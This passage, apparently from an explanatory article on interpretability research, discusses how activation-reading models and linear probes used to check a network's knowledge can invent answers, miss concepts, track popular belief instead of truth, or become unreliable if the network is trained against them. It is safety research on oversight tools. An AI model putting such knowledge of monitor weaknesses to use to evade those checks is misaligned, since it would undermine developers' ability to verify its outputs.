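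Karvonen and colleagues say that their readers often guess wrong and answer even at low confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the released readers' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove random inventions, but it won't remove those that come from the reader's settled expectations, such as a country guessed from a surname, because the reader will make the same guess each time.

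Readers can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the reader's ability to put it into words, and studies fine-tuned readers with blind spots for particular concepts. So if a reader's output doesn't mention the diamond, the owner can't conclude that the network has no information about it.

### What planted errors leave out

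A linear probe invents far less than a large reader, but it may pick up what well-informed people believe instead of what the network represents as true. Mallen and colleagues list properties that a representation of truth should have, rather than defining truth. For example, it should agree with people in cases where people are confident, be useful for the network's predictions and stay the same when someone rephrases the question. A representation of what well-informed people believe would have these properties too. The same doubt applies to the direction for truth that survives instruction tuning in some models.

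Tests on the quirky models can't show whether a probe has learned what is true or what most people would say, because no one believes that 41 + 32 is 83. A probe that had learned either would have passed every test on Bob's arithmetic. The dataset about capitals comes closest to a mistake people really make, but it was one of the two where fine-tuning barely taught the error.

A planted error is also new to the network, which learned the right answer in pre-training and received the wrong one later, marked with Bob's name. A popular mistake about a medicine arrives during pre-training, in the same documents as the facts and often unmarked. The network may never have worked out the right answer, and then a probe has nothing to find. Mallen and colleagues suggest testing preference-trained models next, preferably with no sign in the prompt of which labels are unreliable. They also doubt that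 a network keeps the knowledge of every character it can write available in every context, since its activations have limited capacity.

Even so, they argue, a probe no more accurate than the assistant is useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the assistant and the probe each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the probe will disagree with the assistant on about 90 of the assistant's 100 mistakes, and a developer can find those 90 by rechecking the roughly 180 answers on which the two disagree. If both learned from the same labellers and share their misconceptions, the probe may disagree on hardly any of the 100. Training a network against its own probe can make the probe unreliable, so developers who want a second opinion have a reason to keep the probe out of the training loss.
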